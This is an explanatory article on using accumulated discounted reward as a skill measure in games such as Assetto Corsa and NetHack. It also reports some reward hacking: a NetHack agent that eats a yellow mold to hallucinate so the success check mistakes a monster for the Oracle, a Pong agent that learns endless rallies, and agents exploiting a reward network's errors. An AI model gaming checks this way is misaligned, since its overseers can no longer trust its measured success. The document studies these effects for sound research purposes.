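# Accumulated Discounted Reward as a Measure of Skill in Games That Have No Natural Metric

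## Reward, return and games with no natural measure of skill

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Accumulated discounted reward is the total reward over a period of time, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Researchers mostly use it as a target for training, but some also report it as a measure of how well an agent plays or drives in tasks where no lap time, game score or win rate would be a suitable measure. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) did this in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* for an agent that steers a car in the racing game *Assetto Corsa*. They trained a network on a person's judgements of good and bad driving, and graded the agent by the reward that the network gave it.

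Whether such a number measures skill depends on what goes into it, and on why nobody has a better one.

### From one step of driving to a ranking of drivers

For example, suppose an agent drives a car on a four-lane road and must stay in the second lane from the right. Several times a second, it receives a picture of the road, called the state, and picks an action: steer left, steer right or do nothing. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the sequence of pictures and actions from the start of a drive to its end.

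A reward is a number for each step of the trajectory. Let a step in the correct lane earn +1 and any other step −1. The return is the sum of these rewards, and it comes in two versions. The undiscounted return adds them up as they are. The discounted return multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose one drive begins in the lane and drifts out of it, with rewards +1, +1, +1, −1, −1. Another begins outside the lane and enters it, with rewards −1, −1, +1, +1, +1. Both have an undiscounted return of 1 and an average reward of 0.2 per step. With γ at 0.9, the drive that drifts out has a return of 1.32 and the drive that recovers has a return of 0.30, so discounting alone makes the first drive look better.

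Each of these numbers describes a single drive. To compare drivers, an evaluator needs a performance metric, a rule J that gives every policy a number, with a higher number counting as better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual choice of J, which is the policy's expected return over the drives it might produce from a range of starting positions. The mean return over a sample of drives estimates J. Different metrics generally produce different rankings. For example, a policy that weaves through all four lanes may come first by arrival time and last by lane reward.

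The metric and the training reward need not be the same function mathematically. A designer can train policies on lane reward and then rank them by arrival time or collisions. An evaluator who scores an agent by its own learned reward has chosen to use one function for both training and evaluation.

### Where a learned reward comes from

A programmer could write the lane reward in one line of code if the program could read the car's position. When it cannot, or when nobody knows how to write the rule, researchers fit a function, normally a neural network, to human judgements or behaviour. This function is called a learned reward.

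The simplest basis for a reward is a judgement of a single moment. In Hilleli and El-Yaniv's work, a driving instructor marked game images as good or bad, which the researchers coded as +1 and −1. They then trained a network to map each image to a number between −1 and 1 by minimising the mean squared difference from those labels. Labelling continued until they were satisfied with the network's accuracy on a test set. Such labels are easy to give but don't show how bad a moment is, so a car with one wheel over the line and a car in the ditch both get −1.

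People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to grade either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked for the better one; the person could also call a tie or decline to compare. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over the steps of clip A. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

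P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Two clips with equal sums each have a probability of one half of being chosen, while a lead of one point gives the clip with the higher sum a probability of about 0.73 and a lead of three about 0.95. The difference between two players' chess ratings predicts who wins in the same way. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. Each comparison adds the negative logarithm of the chosen clip's probability to the loss, and a tie counts half for each clip. Only the difference between the two sums matters, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes no predictions when the clips are the same length. The learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and a return of 40 means little without another policy's return to compare it with. The formula contains no discount, although Christiano and colleagues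 trained their agents with γ at 0.99 or 0.995.

A person can also demonstrate the task by driving. Imitation learning copies the expert's actions without producing a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function that best explains them. From recordings of hours spent in the second lane from the right, inverse reinforcement learning would produce a reward that is high in that lane. A reward for keeping a fixed distance from the right-hand barrier would fit the same recordings about as well, but the two rewards would differ as soon as the road gained a lane. Christiano and colleagues add that people cannot easily demonstrate some behaviours, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

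### Why a metric may be missing

A natural metric is a quantity that comes from the task itself and that people accept as a measure of skill at it. One of the clearest examples in driving is the time a car needs for a lap alone on the track. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) recall in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that the first racing agents had the goal of minimizing this time, which was straightforward to implement because there were no other cars. Other tasks lack such a number for different reasons, and the reason determines what an evaluator can do about it.

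Sometimes a natural measure of skill exists, but the evaluator cannot access the data needed to compute it. *Assetto Corsa* is commercial software, so Hilleli and El-Yaniv had only the picture on the screen. Earlier researchers had used open simulators such as TORCS, which let them read the car's distance from the roadside and its angle to the road. With those variables, or with image processing good enough to recover them, Hilleli and El-Yaniv could have measured the share of time the car spent in its lane and checked the learned reward against it.

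In other tasks, the available metric covers only part of the skill. In a race with several cars, finishing position is still available, but a driver can gain places by shoving rivals off the road. Ma and colleagues give winning races "while maintaining good sportsmanship" as an example of behaviour that most people recognise but that is hard to quantify. They had a vision-language model, which takes in video as well as text, compare the agents' drives instead. An evaluator can also keep the partial metric and add others, such as a count of collisions, as long as nobody presents finishing position as a measure of all racing skill.

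More measurement does not help when people disagree about what counts as skill. Knox and colleagues name passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that values and driving culture may differ substantially between regions. A passenger late for a train and a cyclist on the shoulder can agree on every speed and distance in an overtaking manoeuvre and still grade it differently. A reward function fitted to their pooled labels would hide that disagreement by averaging it. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function conforms to stakeholders' interests.

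Real tasks can mix these cases. Sportsmanship in racing depends partly on how often a driver makes contact with other cars, which can be counted, and partly on when a hard pass becomes a dirty one, which drivers themselves dispute.

### NetHack: points without progress

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player descends through about fifty levels, fetches the Amulet of Yendor and carries it back to the surface, which players call ascending. Ascension is a natural metric, but it is nearly useless for weak players because a program that never ascends gets zero however much it has improved. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that ranked programs by number of ascensions, then by median in-game score. No program came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

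The score adds up points for killing monsters, collecting gold, reaching deeper levels and other things. Hambro and colleagues argue that a high score generally goes with good play, and report an average of 6.98 million points in a sample of 20,000 winning human games. But they concede that a player can ascend, which wins the game, with as few as 12,200 points, and that some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. A program can also score more than that without being close to a win. The winning program had a median score of 5,300, but one in twenty of its games as a Valkyrie, an easy starting character, passed 30,000, and Hambro and colleagues describe it as far short of ascension.

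Ranking by the median also affected how the programs played. Some stayed on the top levels, which protected weak characters from dangerous monsters but probably contributed to the many deaths by starvation, since a player who does not explore runs out of food. Some ended a game early once they had passed a certain score, to save evaluation time. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes how the winner stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly. This may have been prudence rather than an attempt to gain points, since a strong character survives longer further down.

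Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) replaced the score with a measure they call progression in *BALROG*, a set of game tests for language models. They used a dataset of human games to calculate how likely a player was to win after reaching each dungeon level, and did the same for each experience level, the game's measure of a character's strength. An agent's progression is the higher of its two probabilities, with the start of the game at 0 percent and ascension at 100 percent.

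The measure remains in use. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, report it next to score and depth, because the score is not always aligned with winning. They tested 14 language models and compared play by single keystrokes with play by ready-made routines for exploring, fighting and the like:

| Average over 14 models | Keystrokes only | Routines only | Ratio |
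|---|---|---|---|
| Progression (percent) | 0.69 | 1.98 | 2.9 |
| In-game score | 83.9 | 318.3 | 3.8 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.4 |

The routines score better on all three measures, so at this low level of play the choice of measure changes the size of the gain but not the ranking.

Progression is flawed too, because its probabilities come from human games, and people seldom reach dungeon level 11 with a beginner's character. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, dug down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1 and died with 576 points. At a later checkpoint the agent scored 25,822. Because BALROG takes the higher of the two probabilities, the first game would earn full credit for depth. The old score is the more sensible measure here.

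Even a yes-or-no check can be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Klissarov and colleagues trained a NetHack agent on a reward distilled from a language model's assessments of progress in the game. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, and the environment's check registered success in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts. The agent had found that eating a yellow mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster looks different at each step. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the check counted it as a success.

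NetHack therefore belongs with the games that have a partial metric. People agree on the aim but lack a good numerical measure of play that falls short of it.

### A backflip, and a car that keeps level

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied learning from human comparisons, an existing method, to far more complex behaviour than anyone had before. Most of their tasks had a reward, but the researchers hid it from the agent. This deliberately made the metric unreadable to the agent and let the researchers check the results against the true reward afterwards. In seven Atari games they also blacked out the score on the screen, and in most of these experiments hired contractors compared clips of the agent's behaviour after reading a sentence or two about the task. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement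 learning achieved. The Atari results were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent that learned from human feedback never got past the first level.

A few further behaviours had no reward to hide, and for these the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. Meanwhile the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper. Another simulated robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg.

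The driving task in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) used Enduro, an Atari racing game. The normal aim is to pass as many cars as possible, but the researchers taught the agent to drive alongside them. The written instruction for this mode was to avoid both passing and being passed, and it also allowed an empty road. After roughly 1,300 comparisons and four million frames of play, the car stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars "for a substantial fraction of the episode", though changes in the background confused the agent.

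The backflip has a partial metric, although the paper calls it unclear how anyone would write a reward for these tasks by hand. OpenAI published a hand-written backflip reward, which had taken two hours to write, in a post signed by two of the paper's authors. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height and a few other terms. A robot trained on this reward does flip, but the result is "a lot less elegant" than the flip of the robot that learned from people. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) trained a comparison agent on a hand-written reward that gives more reward for more backflips in a given time. These metrics are partial because they leave out elegance. Keeping level with other cars in Enduro also has a partial metric, at least in principle, since somebody with access to the game's memory could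 count the cars that pass in either direction. The game's own score doesn't measure this skill, because it rewards overtaking, which the agent had learned to avoid.

Christiano and colleagues judged success on these behaviours by eye. They write that where no reward function exists, all they can do is start from a goal in ordinary language, ask a human how well the agent fulfils it, and show videos. This is weak evidence by the standards of a benchmark, because the people who chose the goal also gave the feedback, and "a substantial fraction" is too vague to compare with another agent's result. Although they had a learned reward for each of these behaviours, they did not offer its total as proof of skill.

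Another of their experiments suggests that this was wise. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. They could identify the fault because Pong has a score. The backflip has none, so someone would have had to look for a similar fault on video.

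## The Assetto Corsa steering agent scored by its own learned reward

Hilleli and El-Yaniv first described their steering agent in a preprint (2016), then presented the work at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, as *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator* (2018). They describe the same agent and give the same accident figures in both versions, but each version has a different argument for grading the agent by the reward that trained it.

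### The driving task

The task is much narrower than driving in general. In every experiment the agent drove a Lotus Elise on a road with no other vehicles. It controlled only the steering, by pressing the left key, the right key or neither. A simple hand-written controller read the speed from the screen and held the car at 50 km/h, so the agent never had to brake for a bend. Hilleli and El-Yaniv also blanked out the speed display in the agent's images so the agent could not read it.

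Each input was a pair of images half a second apart. The game could not run faster than real time, so any delay in the program also delayed the steering. Processing took about 70 milliseconds per step, during which the previous key stayed pressed. Hilleli and El-Yaniv left control of the accelerator and brakes to future work, along with a reward for fast racing.

### Four stages of training

The agent first learned by imitating a person who drove for about two hours on three tracks. The software saved the image and the pressed keys every tenth of a second, which gave about 70,000 examples. The driver went as fast as possible, tried to avoid accidents and ignored the lane markings, which only one track had. A neural network then learned to predict the driver's key from the image. This network, the imitation policy, could already drive the car at a basic level.

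To train the reward network, an instructor labelled about 30,000 new frames, roughly an hour of driving, with +1 if the car was in the second lane from the right and −1 otherwise. These frames came from Black Cat County, the track with lane markings, where the agent would later train. The reward network reached 97 percent accuracy on validation data. Hilleli and El-Yaniv set aside a fifth of their recorded frames for validation, but frames a tenth of a second apart look almost identical. Unless the validation frames came from separate stretches of driving, 97 percent probably overstates the network's accuracy on images unlike those it was trained on.

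Hilleli and El-Yaniv considered a graded reward, with extremely low values for dangerous situations. They kept to two labels because the instructor had to assign them while the car was moving. In their patent on the scheme, El-Yaniv and Hilleli (2022) also note that having only two scores may simplify the instructor's work.

A third network detected danger. A person collected its training data by alternating between safe driving and deliberately driving on or beyond the edge of the road. The label was +1 when the car was on the road and facing the right way, and −1 otherwise. During reinforcement learning, this safety network rated every image. Whenever its rating fell below a threshold, the imitation policy took over the steering until the car was out of danger.

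In the last stage the agent practised without the instructor. It used double deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the discounted return that will follow each possible action and the agent normally picks the one with the highest estimate. The reward at each step came only from the reward network. Hilleli and El-Yaniv set γ to 0.9, so rewards more than a few seconds ahead had almost no influence on the agent's choices. The agent chose one action in twenty at random, which let it try actions it would otherwise have avoided. Training lasted 3.5 million frames, or about four days of play.

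### The case for the score

Both versions give the same rule for judging the result: "Better driving means higher (discounted) accumulated average reward and vice versa." Because "discounted" is in brackets, it is not entirely clear whether the reward is discounted. The main training curves show the average reward per epoch of 15,000 frames, or about 25 minutes of driving at the rate implied by the totals. A companion plot shows the average action-value, which is discounted but consists of the agent's own estimates of its future reward. These estimates can become too high, so the plot can rise even if the driving doesn't improve.

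The average reward is easier to interpret. Since the labels record only whether the car is in its lane, the average roughly measures how much of the time the car spends there. If the network's outputs are close to +1 or −1, an average of 0.6 means the car was in the lane for about 80 percent of the frames, and an average of 0 means half. This is useful for a lane-keeping task, but it doesn't measure smoothness separately, and a car that hugs one edge of the lane can score as well as one in the middle.

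In the preprint, Hilleli and El-Yaniv wrote that the accumulated average reward is a sound measure of performance on the task if the learned reward "reliably reflects the concept of 'good driving'". That condition combines several premises about the labels, the network's accuracy and how the score adds up separate moments. They did not test these premises individually.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv left the sentence out of the AAAI paper. There they base the evaluation "mainly" on reward and name the number of car accidents as a further measure. The preprint already included the accident table to show the benefit of the safety network, so only its role in the evaluation is new. They also became more careful about applications. In the preprint they believed the approach could train robots in the real world, but in the AAAI paper they call this a major open question.

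The second measure improves the argument because an evaluator can now check whether reward and accidents lead to the same conclusion. But the argument still needs the condition that was removed. Without it, the published rule equates better driving with higher reward, which is a stronger claim than the preprint made.

### Accidents as a second measure

The program counted an accident whenever the speed changed by more than a set amount between one frame and the next. This is a sensible method when a game's internal data are inaccessible. The controller normally holds the car at 50 km/h, so a sudden change probably means the car has hit something. The count does not depend on the reward network, so errors in that network cannot distort it directly.

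The method still misses a lot, because it measures hard impacts better than bad steering. By its definition, a car has no accident if it drifts onto the grass without losing much speed or spends the whole drive in the wrong lane. A scrape along a barrier might count once, several times or not at all, depending on how abruptly the speed changes.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv compared three agents during training. One started reinforcement learning with random network weights, one started with the weights of the imitation policy, and one had both the imitation weights and the safety network.

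| Average accidents per epoch | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
| Imitation start | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| Imitation start with safety network | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

The agent with the safety network had the fewest accidents in all four periods, and its reward was consistently higher than that of the agent with only the imitation start. The safety network therefore improved performance by both measures. In a further experiment, it also raised the reward of an agent that started from random weights.

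The agreement is weaker for the other two agents. Starting from the imitation policy instead of a random start cut accidents by 43 percent in the first period and 38 percent in the second. By epochs 12 to 39 the difference had almost vanished, and in the last period the agent with the random start had slightly fewer accidents, 41 against 44.5. For reward, Hilleli and El-Yaniv claim only that the imitation start sped up early learning. They report these agents' rewards as curves, without quantifying any final difference. So both measures show the early advantage, but they do not establish a common ranking of the two agents late in training.

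The reversal in the last period may be chance, because the table gives averages with no measure of their spread. The last period also covers 81 epochs, and the agent with the random start may have been worse at the end despite its better average. Hilleli and El-Yaniv write that in the final epochs both agents with the imitation start could complete tracks without accidents, but they do not say this of the agent with the random start. An accident count for the finished agents, driving without further training, would have shown whether it was worse.

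Averages over training can also understate how well the finished agent drives. An average of 23.3 accidents per 25-minute epoch is about one a minute, which is poor driving on an empty road at 50 km/h, but the same agent could apparently drive whole tracks cleanly by the end. The table's 120 epochs also cover only 1.8 million frames, about half of the 3.5 million that Hilleli and El-Yaniv give as the length of training.

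The table also bears on two of their other claims. They write that the safety network reduced accidents mostly at the start of reinforcement learning. But the agent with the network had 30 percent fewer accidents than the same agent without it in the first period, and 48 percent fewer in the last. They also call all the components of their scheme essential to effective reinforcement learning. The imitation start clearly reduced accidents early on, but the late figures do not show that the agent needed it to become a good driver.

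### Takeovers and random actions

An average reward measures the performance of whatever was steering the car, and during training this was not always the learned policy. The imitation policy steered when the safety network classified a state as unsafe. Unless Hilleli and El-Yaniv excluded those frames from the average, the score of the agent with the safety network partly reflects the imitation policy's driving.

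It is unclear whether these takeovers raised or lowered the score. The fallback policy had learned from a driver who ignored lanes, so it would not have learned to return to the correct one. But it could keep the car on the road, which let the agent steer back into the lane and collect reward. Takeovers became rarer as training went on, which Hilleli and El-Yaniv attribute to the agent's growing skill. If so, the later scores reflect the learned policy better than the early ones do.

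How to interpret the score also depends on whether the fallback remained in use after training. *Ignition* (2018), a later paper on self-driving in *Assetto Corsa*, describes the safety network as effectively limiting the actions that the final model could choose. If so, the score measures the learned policy and the safety network together, and should be reported that way. Testing the system with the safety network switched off would show how well the learned policy drove by itself.

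The random actions probably matter less. The agent makes about ten decisions a second and one in twenty is random, so it acts randomly roughly every two seconds, and a third of those actions would match its preferred action by chance. Random actions can still push the car out of its lane, so the training score may understate what the policy could do without them. All the agents in the table had the same rate of random actions, so comparing their scores is fairer than judging any one score alone.

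The program restarted the game when the car stood still or drove in the wrong direction, so a car stuck after a crash did not go on collecting low rewards. This limited how much a crash lowered the agent's average reward, and is one way an agent could have many accidents and still earn a respectable reward.

### Better than the demonstration?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv claim in both versions that the final agent outperformed the instructor's initial demonstration. Their evidence is that this agent received more reward than the imitation policy, which averaged −0.45.

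The imitation policy was a poor baseline for this purpose because its demonstrator had ignored lanes. By the rough conversion above, its score of −0.45 corresponds to being in the right lane about 27 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected of a driver who wandered evenly across a four-lane road. A competent driver who did not know the rule would probably score about the same, so the score is weak evidence of how well the policy could steer.

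The network also differs from the demonstration it copied. Imitation policies make small errors, which can take the car into situations the demonstrator never met, where they make more errors. A fair test of the claim would at least require scoring the human's own driving, with the human aiming for the designated lane.

The AAAI paper concedes that the comparison is not exactly "apples to apples" and notes that only the reinforcement learning agent had trained for a designated lane. The preprint makes the claim without this warning. The AAAI paper still uses the word "outperformed", although the evidence supports only the claim that an agent trained on the lane reward collected more of it than an agent that was not.

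Though modest, this result supports Hilleli and El-Yaniv's main point, that a person can teach a skill by judging it without being able to demonstrate it well. Their agent learned to keep to a lane from an hour of labels, with no lane-keeping demonstrations. They describe the instructor as unable to do the lane task herself, but they give no score for her attempts, so the study does not show that the agent surpassed her.

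### An agent trained on a fifth of the labels

In one experiment, Hilleli and El-Yaniv separated the reward used for training from the reward used for scoring. They trained a second reward network on 20 percent of the lane data, about 6,000 frames. Its validation accuracy was 66 percent, compared with 97 percent for the full network. They then trained one agent with the reward from each network and scored both agents with the full network.

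The agent that learned from the weaker network did worse, and Hilleli and El-Yaniv plausibly conclude that the reward must generalise the instructor's judgements correctly to new images. The weaker network's accuracy of 66 percent may even overstate what it had learned, because if two thirds of the validation frames were outside the lane, a network that always output "bad" would be just as accurate.

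Scoring both agents with the full network is better than scoring each with its own reward. If the weaker network wrongly assigned high rewards to the neighbouring lane, an agent trained on it could settle there and receive an excellent score from that network. The full network would probably give the same drive a lower score. Using one network also puts both agents' results on the same scale.

But the full network scored both agents, and one of them had trained on it, which gave that agent an advantage unrelated to driving. Suppose the network misclassified some stretch of the shoulder as the designated lane. An agent trained on it could learn to exploit the mistake and raise its score, which is a form of overoptimization. The agent trained on the weaker network would have had no particular reason to learn to do the same.

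With accuracies as far apart as 97 and 66 percent, this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It would matter more in a contest between two good reward networks, where each might favour the agent that had trained on it. Hilleli and El-Yaniv could have avoided the problem by having the instructor label frames from both agents' final drives. Those labels would also have covered the situations that the trained agents reached, some of which the original hour of labelling may have missed. In the patent, they propose a similar step for training, in which the instructor scores the updated agent's states and a new reward network learns from those scores. They suggest that repeating the cycle may improve the robot's accuracy.

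## What a sum or average of discounted reward measures

Suppose the reward network in the steering study never makes a mistake, so every frame in the designated lane earns +1 and every other frame earns −1. A driver's score still depends on whether the evaluator reports the undiscounted return, the average reward per frame or the discounted return.

With lane rewards, the undiscounted return is the number of frames in the lane minus the number outside it. The share of time spent in the lane is (1 + average reward) / 2. The discounted return has no such simple meaning, because it also depends on when the car was in the lane. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists discounted-reward and average-reward tasks as separate kinds of problem.

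### One second of road

The steering agent processed 3.5 million frames in about four days, so each frame lasted roughly 0.1 seconds. With γ at 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on sum to 10 over an endless drive. Researchers call this total, 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, as if the score counted ten frames in full and ignored the rest. Ten frames last about one second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres. An event five seconds ahead has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

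A related way to judge a discount factor is to calculate how long a reward takes to lose most of its weight. Knox, lead author of the paper on driving rewards, does this in his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* for steps of 0.1 seconds, which he says are common in autonomous driving. The table adds the effective horizon to his figures.

| γ | Effective horizon | Distance at 50 km/h | Weight falls to 10% after | Weight falls to 1% after |
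|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 s | 14 m | 2.19 s | 4.37 s |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 139 m | 22.9 s | 45.8 s |
| 0.999 | 100 s | 1.4 km | 230 s | 460 s |

A short horizon does less harm in training than these figures suggest. On an empty road at moderate speed, a steering correction improves the reward quickly, so an agent that looks a second or two ahead can probably learn to stay in its lane. Researchers often train with a shorter horizon than they use for evaluation. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives the example of simulated robot tasks where the usual γ of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, while the evaluation covers 1,000. But a grade for a whole drive would depend almost entirely on the first few seconds if it were a discounted return with γ at 0.9.

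### A ranking reversed by discounting

Driver A stays in the lane for the first 20 frames, then leaves it and never returns. Driver B starts outside the lane, enters it after 7 frames and stays there. Driver B is clearly better at keeping to the lane.

With γ at 0.9, A's two good seconds add 8.8 to the discounted return and the endless bad driving afterwards subtracts only 1.2, for a total of 7.6. B's first 0.7 seconds subtract 5.2 and all the good driving afterwards adds 4.8, for a total of −0.4. The first seven frames carry 52 percent of the total weight, so a driver who is outside the lane for all seven cannot score above zero.

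| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | −63.6 | 86.4 |
| Average reward over 15,000 frames | −0.997 | 0.999 |

The ranking changes at a γ of about 0.945. This value follows from the 20 and 7 frames in the example rather than from lane-keeping itself, and the rankings of other pairs of drivers would change at other values.

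The problem comes from counting only from the start of the drive. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, object to this for continuing tasks, which do not divide naturally into episodes. They see no reason to treat the starting states specially, because the agent may never return to them. Highway driving is close to a continuing task. Racing is different, because every race has a standing start and handling it is part of the skill. Still, few people would want the start to decide more than half of a driver's grade.

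### Counting from every point of the drive

The reversal disappears if the evaluator counts from typical moments of each driver's own driving. Over a very long drive, a policy spends a certain share of its time in each state. These shares make up its long-run distribution. If a drive starts in a state drawn at random from that distribution, the next state follows the same distribution, and so does every later one. The expected reward is therefore the same at every step, and equals the policy's average reward, written r̄. The expected discounted return is then

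r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ).

Naik and colleagues state that, for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, the mean discounted return equals the average reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the mean discounted return is ten times the average reward. For a given γ, the multiplier is the same positive number for every policy, so both measures rank policies in the same order.

The same thing happens in a recorded drive. Suppose an evaluator calculates the discounted return from each frame onwards and averages the results. The reward at frame 500 has weight 1 in the return from frame 500, 0.9 in the return from frame 499, 0.81 in the return from frame 498, and so on back to the start. These weights add up to almost exactly 10, as do the weights for every other frame except the first few dozen. Over a long drive, driver A now scores close to −10 and driver B close to 10.

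This works only if each policy starts from its own long-run distribution. If an evaluator starts both drivers from the same set of positions, the scores again depend on how each driver handles the first second or so, and the ranking can change with γ. Starting states can matter in training too. *Approximate Optimal Filter for Linear Gaussian Time-invariant Systems* (2021) describes training policies with several discount factors to estimate a hidden state from noisy measurements. The choice of factor had no significant effect, which the paper attributes to starting states that already followed a steady distribution.

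### The meaning of "(discounted) accumulated average reward"

Because of this identity, the average reward per frame and the discounted return averaged over all frames give the same ranking. If Hilleli and El-Yaniv meant either of these, the brackets around "discounted" in their phrase are harmless. If they meant the discounted return from the start of each drive, driver A could beat driver B. Their main curves show average reward per epoch, which fits the first reading.

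The identity also gives a rough check on the other curve, the average action-value. With γ at 0.9, this estimate of future reward should be about ten times the average reward in the same epoch, and a much larger value would suggest an overestimate. The ratio may not be exactly ten, because the estimates assume that the agent always takes its preferred action, while the measured reward includes random actions and takeovers by the imitation policy.

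Despite this identity, training with a discount may not maximize average reward, because Q-learning picks the action that looks best from the current state, which may not be best for the long-run average. Naik and colleagues give an example in which going left earns 1 point immediately and going right earns 2 points after five steps. With γ at 0.8, the discounted value of the 2 points is less than 1, so the agent goes left, but with γ at 0.9 it is more than 1, so the agent goes right. The discount factor therefore changes what the agent learns to do, even if the evaluator then plots undiscounted average reward.

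The average reward curve therefore measures something slightly different from what the steering agent was trained to maximize. If the curve levels off at a low value, the agent may have learned badly, or it may have learned well with too short a horizon. Training a second agent with γ at 0.99 and comparing average rewards would help distinguish these two cases.

The imitation policy's average of −0.45 is not good evidence that it favoured the designated lane, because a driver who ignores lanes would be expected to average −0.5, and errors in the reward network could account for the difference. If the network's outputs were typically ±0.9 instead of ±1, an average of −0.45 would mean that 25 percent of frames were in the lane, the same share as for a driver who ignores lanes. If the outputs were ±1 but the network misclassified 3 percent of in-lane frames and 3 percent of out-of-lane frames,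 the true share would be about 26 percent.

### Whether to discount a score

Researchers generally discount rewards in training but not when they report results. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes this practice for Atari games, where researchers usually report the average undiscounted reward per episode. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the resulting loss the "metric gap", which is the difference in undiscounted performance between the best policy overall and the policy that is best by the discounted measure used in training.

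Researchers discount rewards in training largely for practical reasons. A discount keeps the return finite in a task that never ends and helps the learning algorithm converge. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with a lower γ than with γ = 1, even when the objective has no discount. An evaluator who adds up recorded rewards does not have this problem, because no algorithm has to converge.

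Knox therefore distinguishes the learning algorithm's discount factor from the one in the task definition, which determines which policies count as better. He recommends no discounting in the definition of any task with episodes. He argues that people do not evaluate outcomes with exponential discounting and that discounting makes a return harder to interpret. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the first point more cautiously, writing that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor is suitable for general use, for instance as a model of human preferences.

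Naik and colleagues go further. In a continuing task, researchers usually call a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted return from every state. This definition does not rank two policies if each does better from different states. A policy that is best from every state exists in principle, but a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent it, so there may be no best policy among those the agent could learn. Average reward avoids this problem by giving every policy a single number.

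This objection is weaker against a score than against a training method. An evaluator who fixes the starting states and γ gets one number for every policy and can rank them all. Naik and colleagues accept that such a measure could be useful in some applications, but they think it evaluates a different task from the continuing one. They also discuss an algorithm that maximizes the discounted return averaged over the policy's own long-run distribution. Citing Sutton and Barto, they note that γ would then be only a tuning parameter and would not affect the objective.

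Setting γ close to 1 is a possible compromise. Above some critical value of γ, the policy with the best discounted return also has the best average reward. But that value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which is normally unknown, and Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. An evaluator with a recording can easily compute the discounted return with a γ of 0.9999, but this seems to offer no advantage over the plain average.

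The best argument for discounting a score is that people often prefer to get things done sooner. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how discounting affects tasks in which the agent earns a single reward for success at the end. If every episode has the same length, the policy with the highest discounted return also has the highest chance of success, but if episodes can end early, quick success counts for more. For example, with γ at 0.99, an agent that succeeds in 60 percent of episodes, each time at step 20, scores 0.49, while one that succeeds in 90 percent, each time at step 100, scores 0.33. The paper recommends setting γ to 1 if the aim is to maximize the probability of success.

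*ProCredit* (2026) calls a similar effect a "length tax". Each extra step that earns nothing multiplies all later rewards by another factor of γ, so with γ at 0.9 it reduces their value by 10 percent. The paper finds the effect in training records from models of three sizes, where, among successful attempts at the same task, longer ones received less return than shorter ones.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately uses discounting to make language models reason more briefly. It recommends lowering γ as far as possible without reducing undiscounted accuracy in training. Undiscounted accuracy thus serves as a separate check on the quality of the answers.

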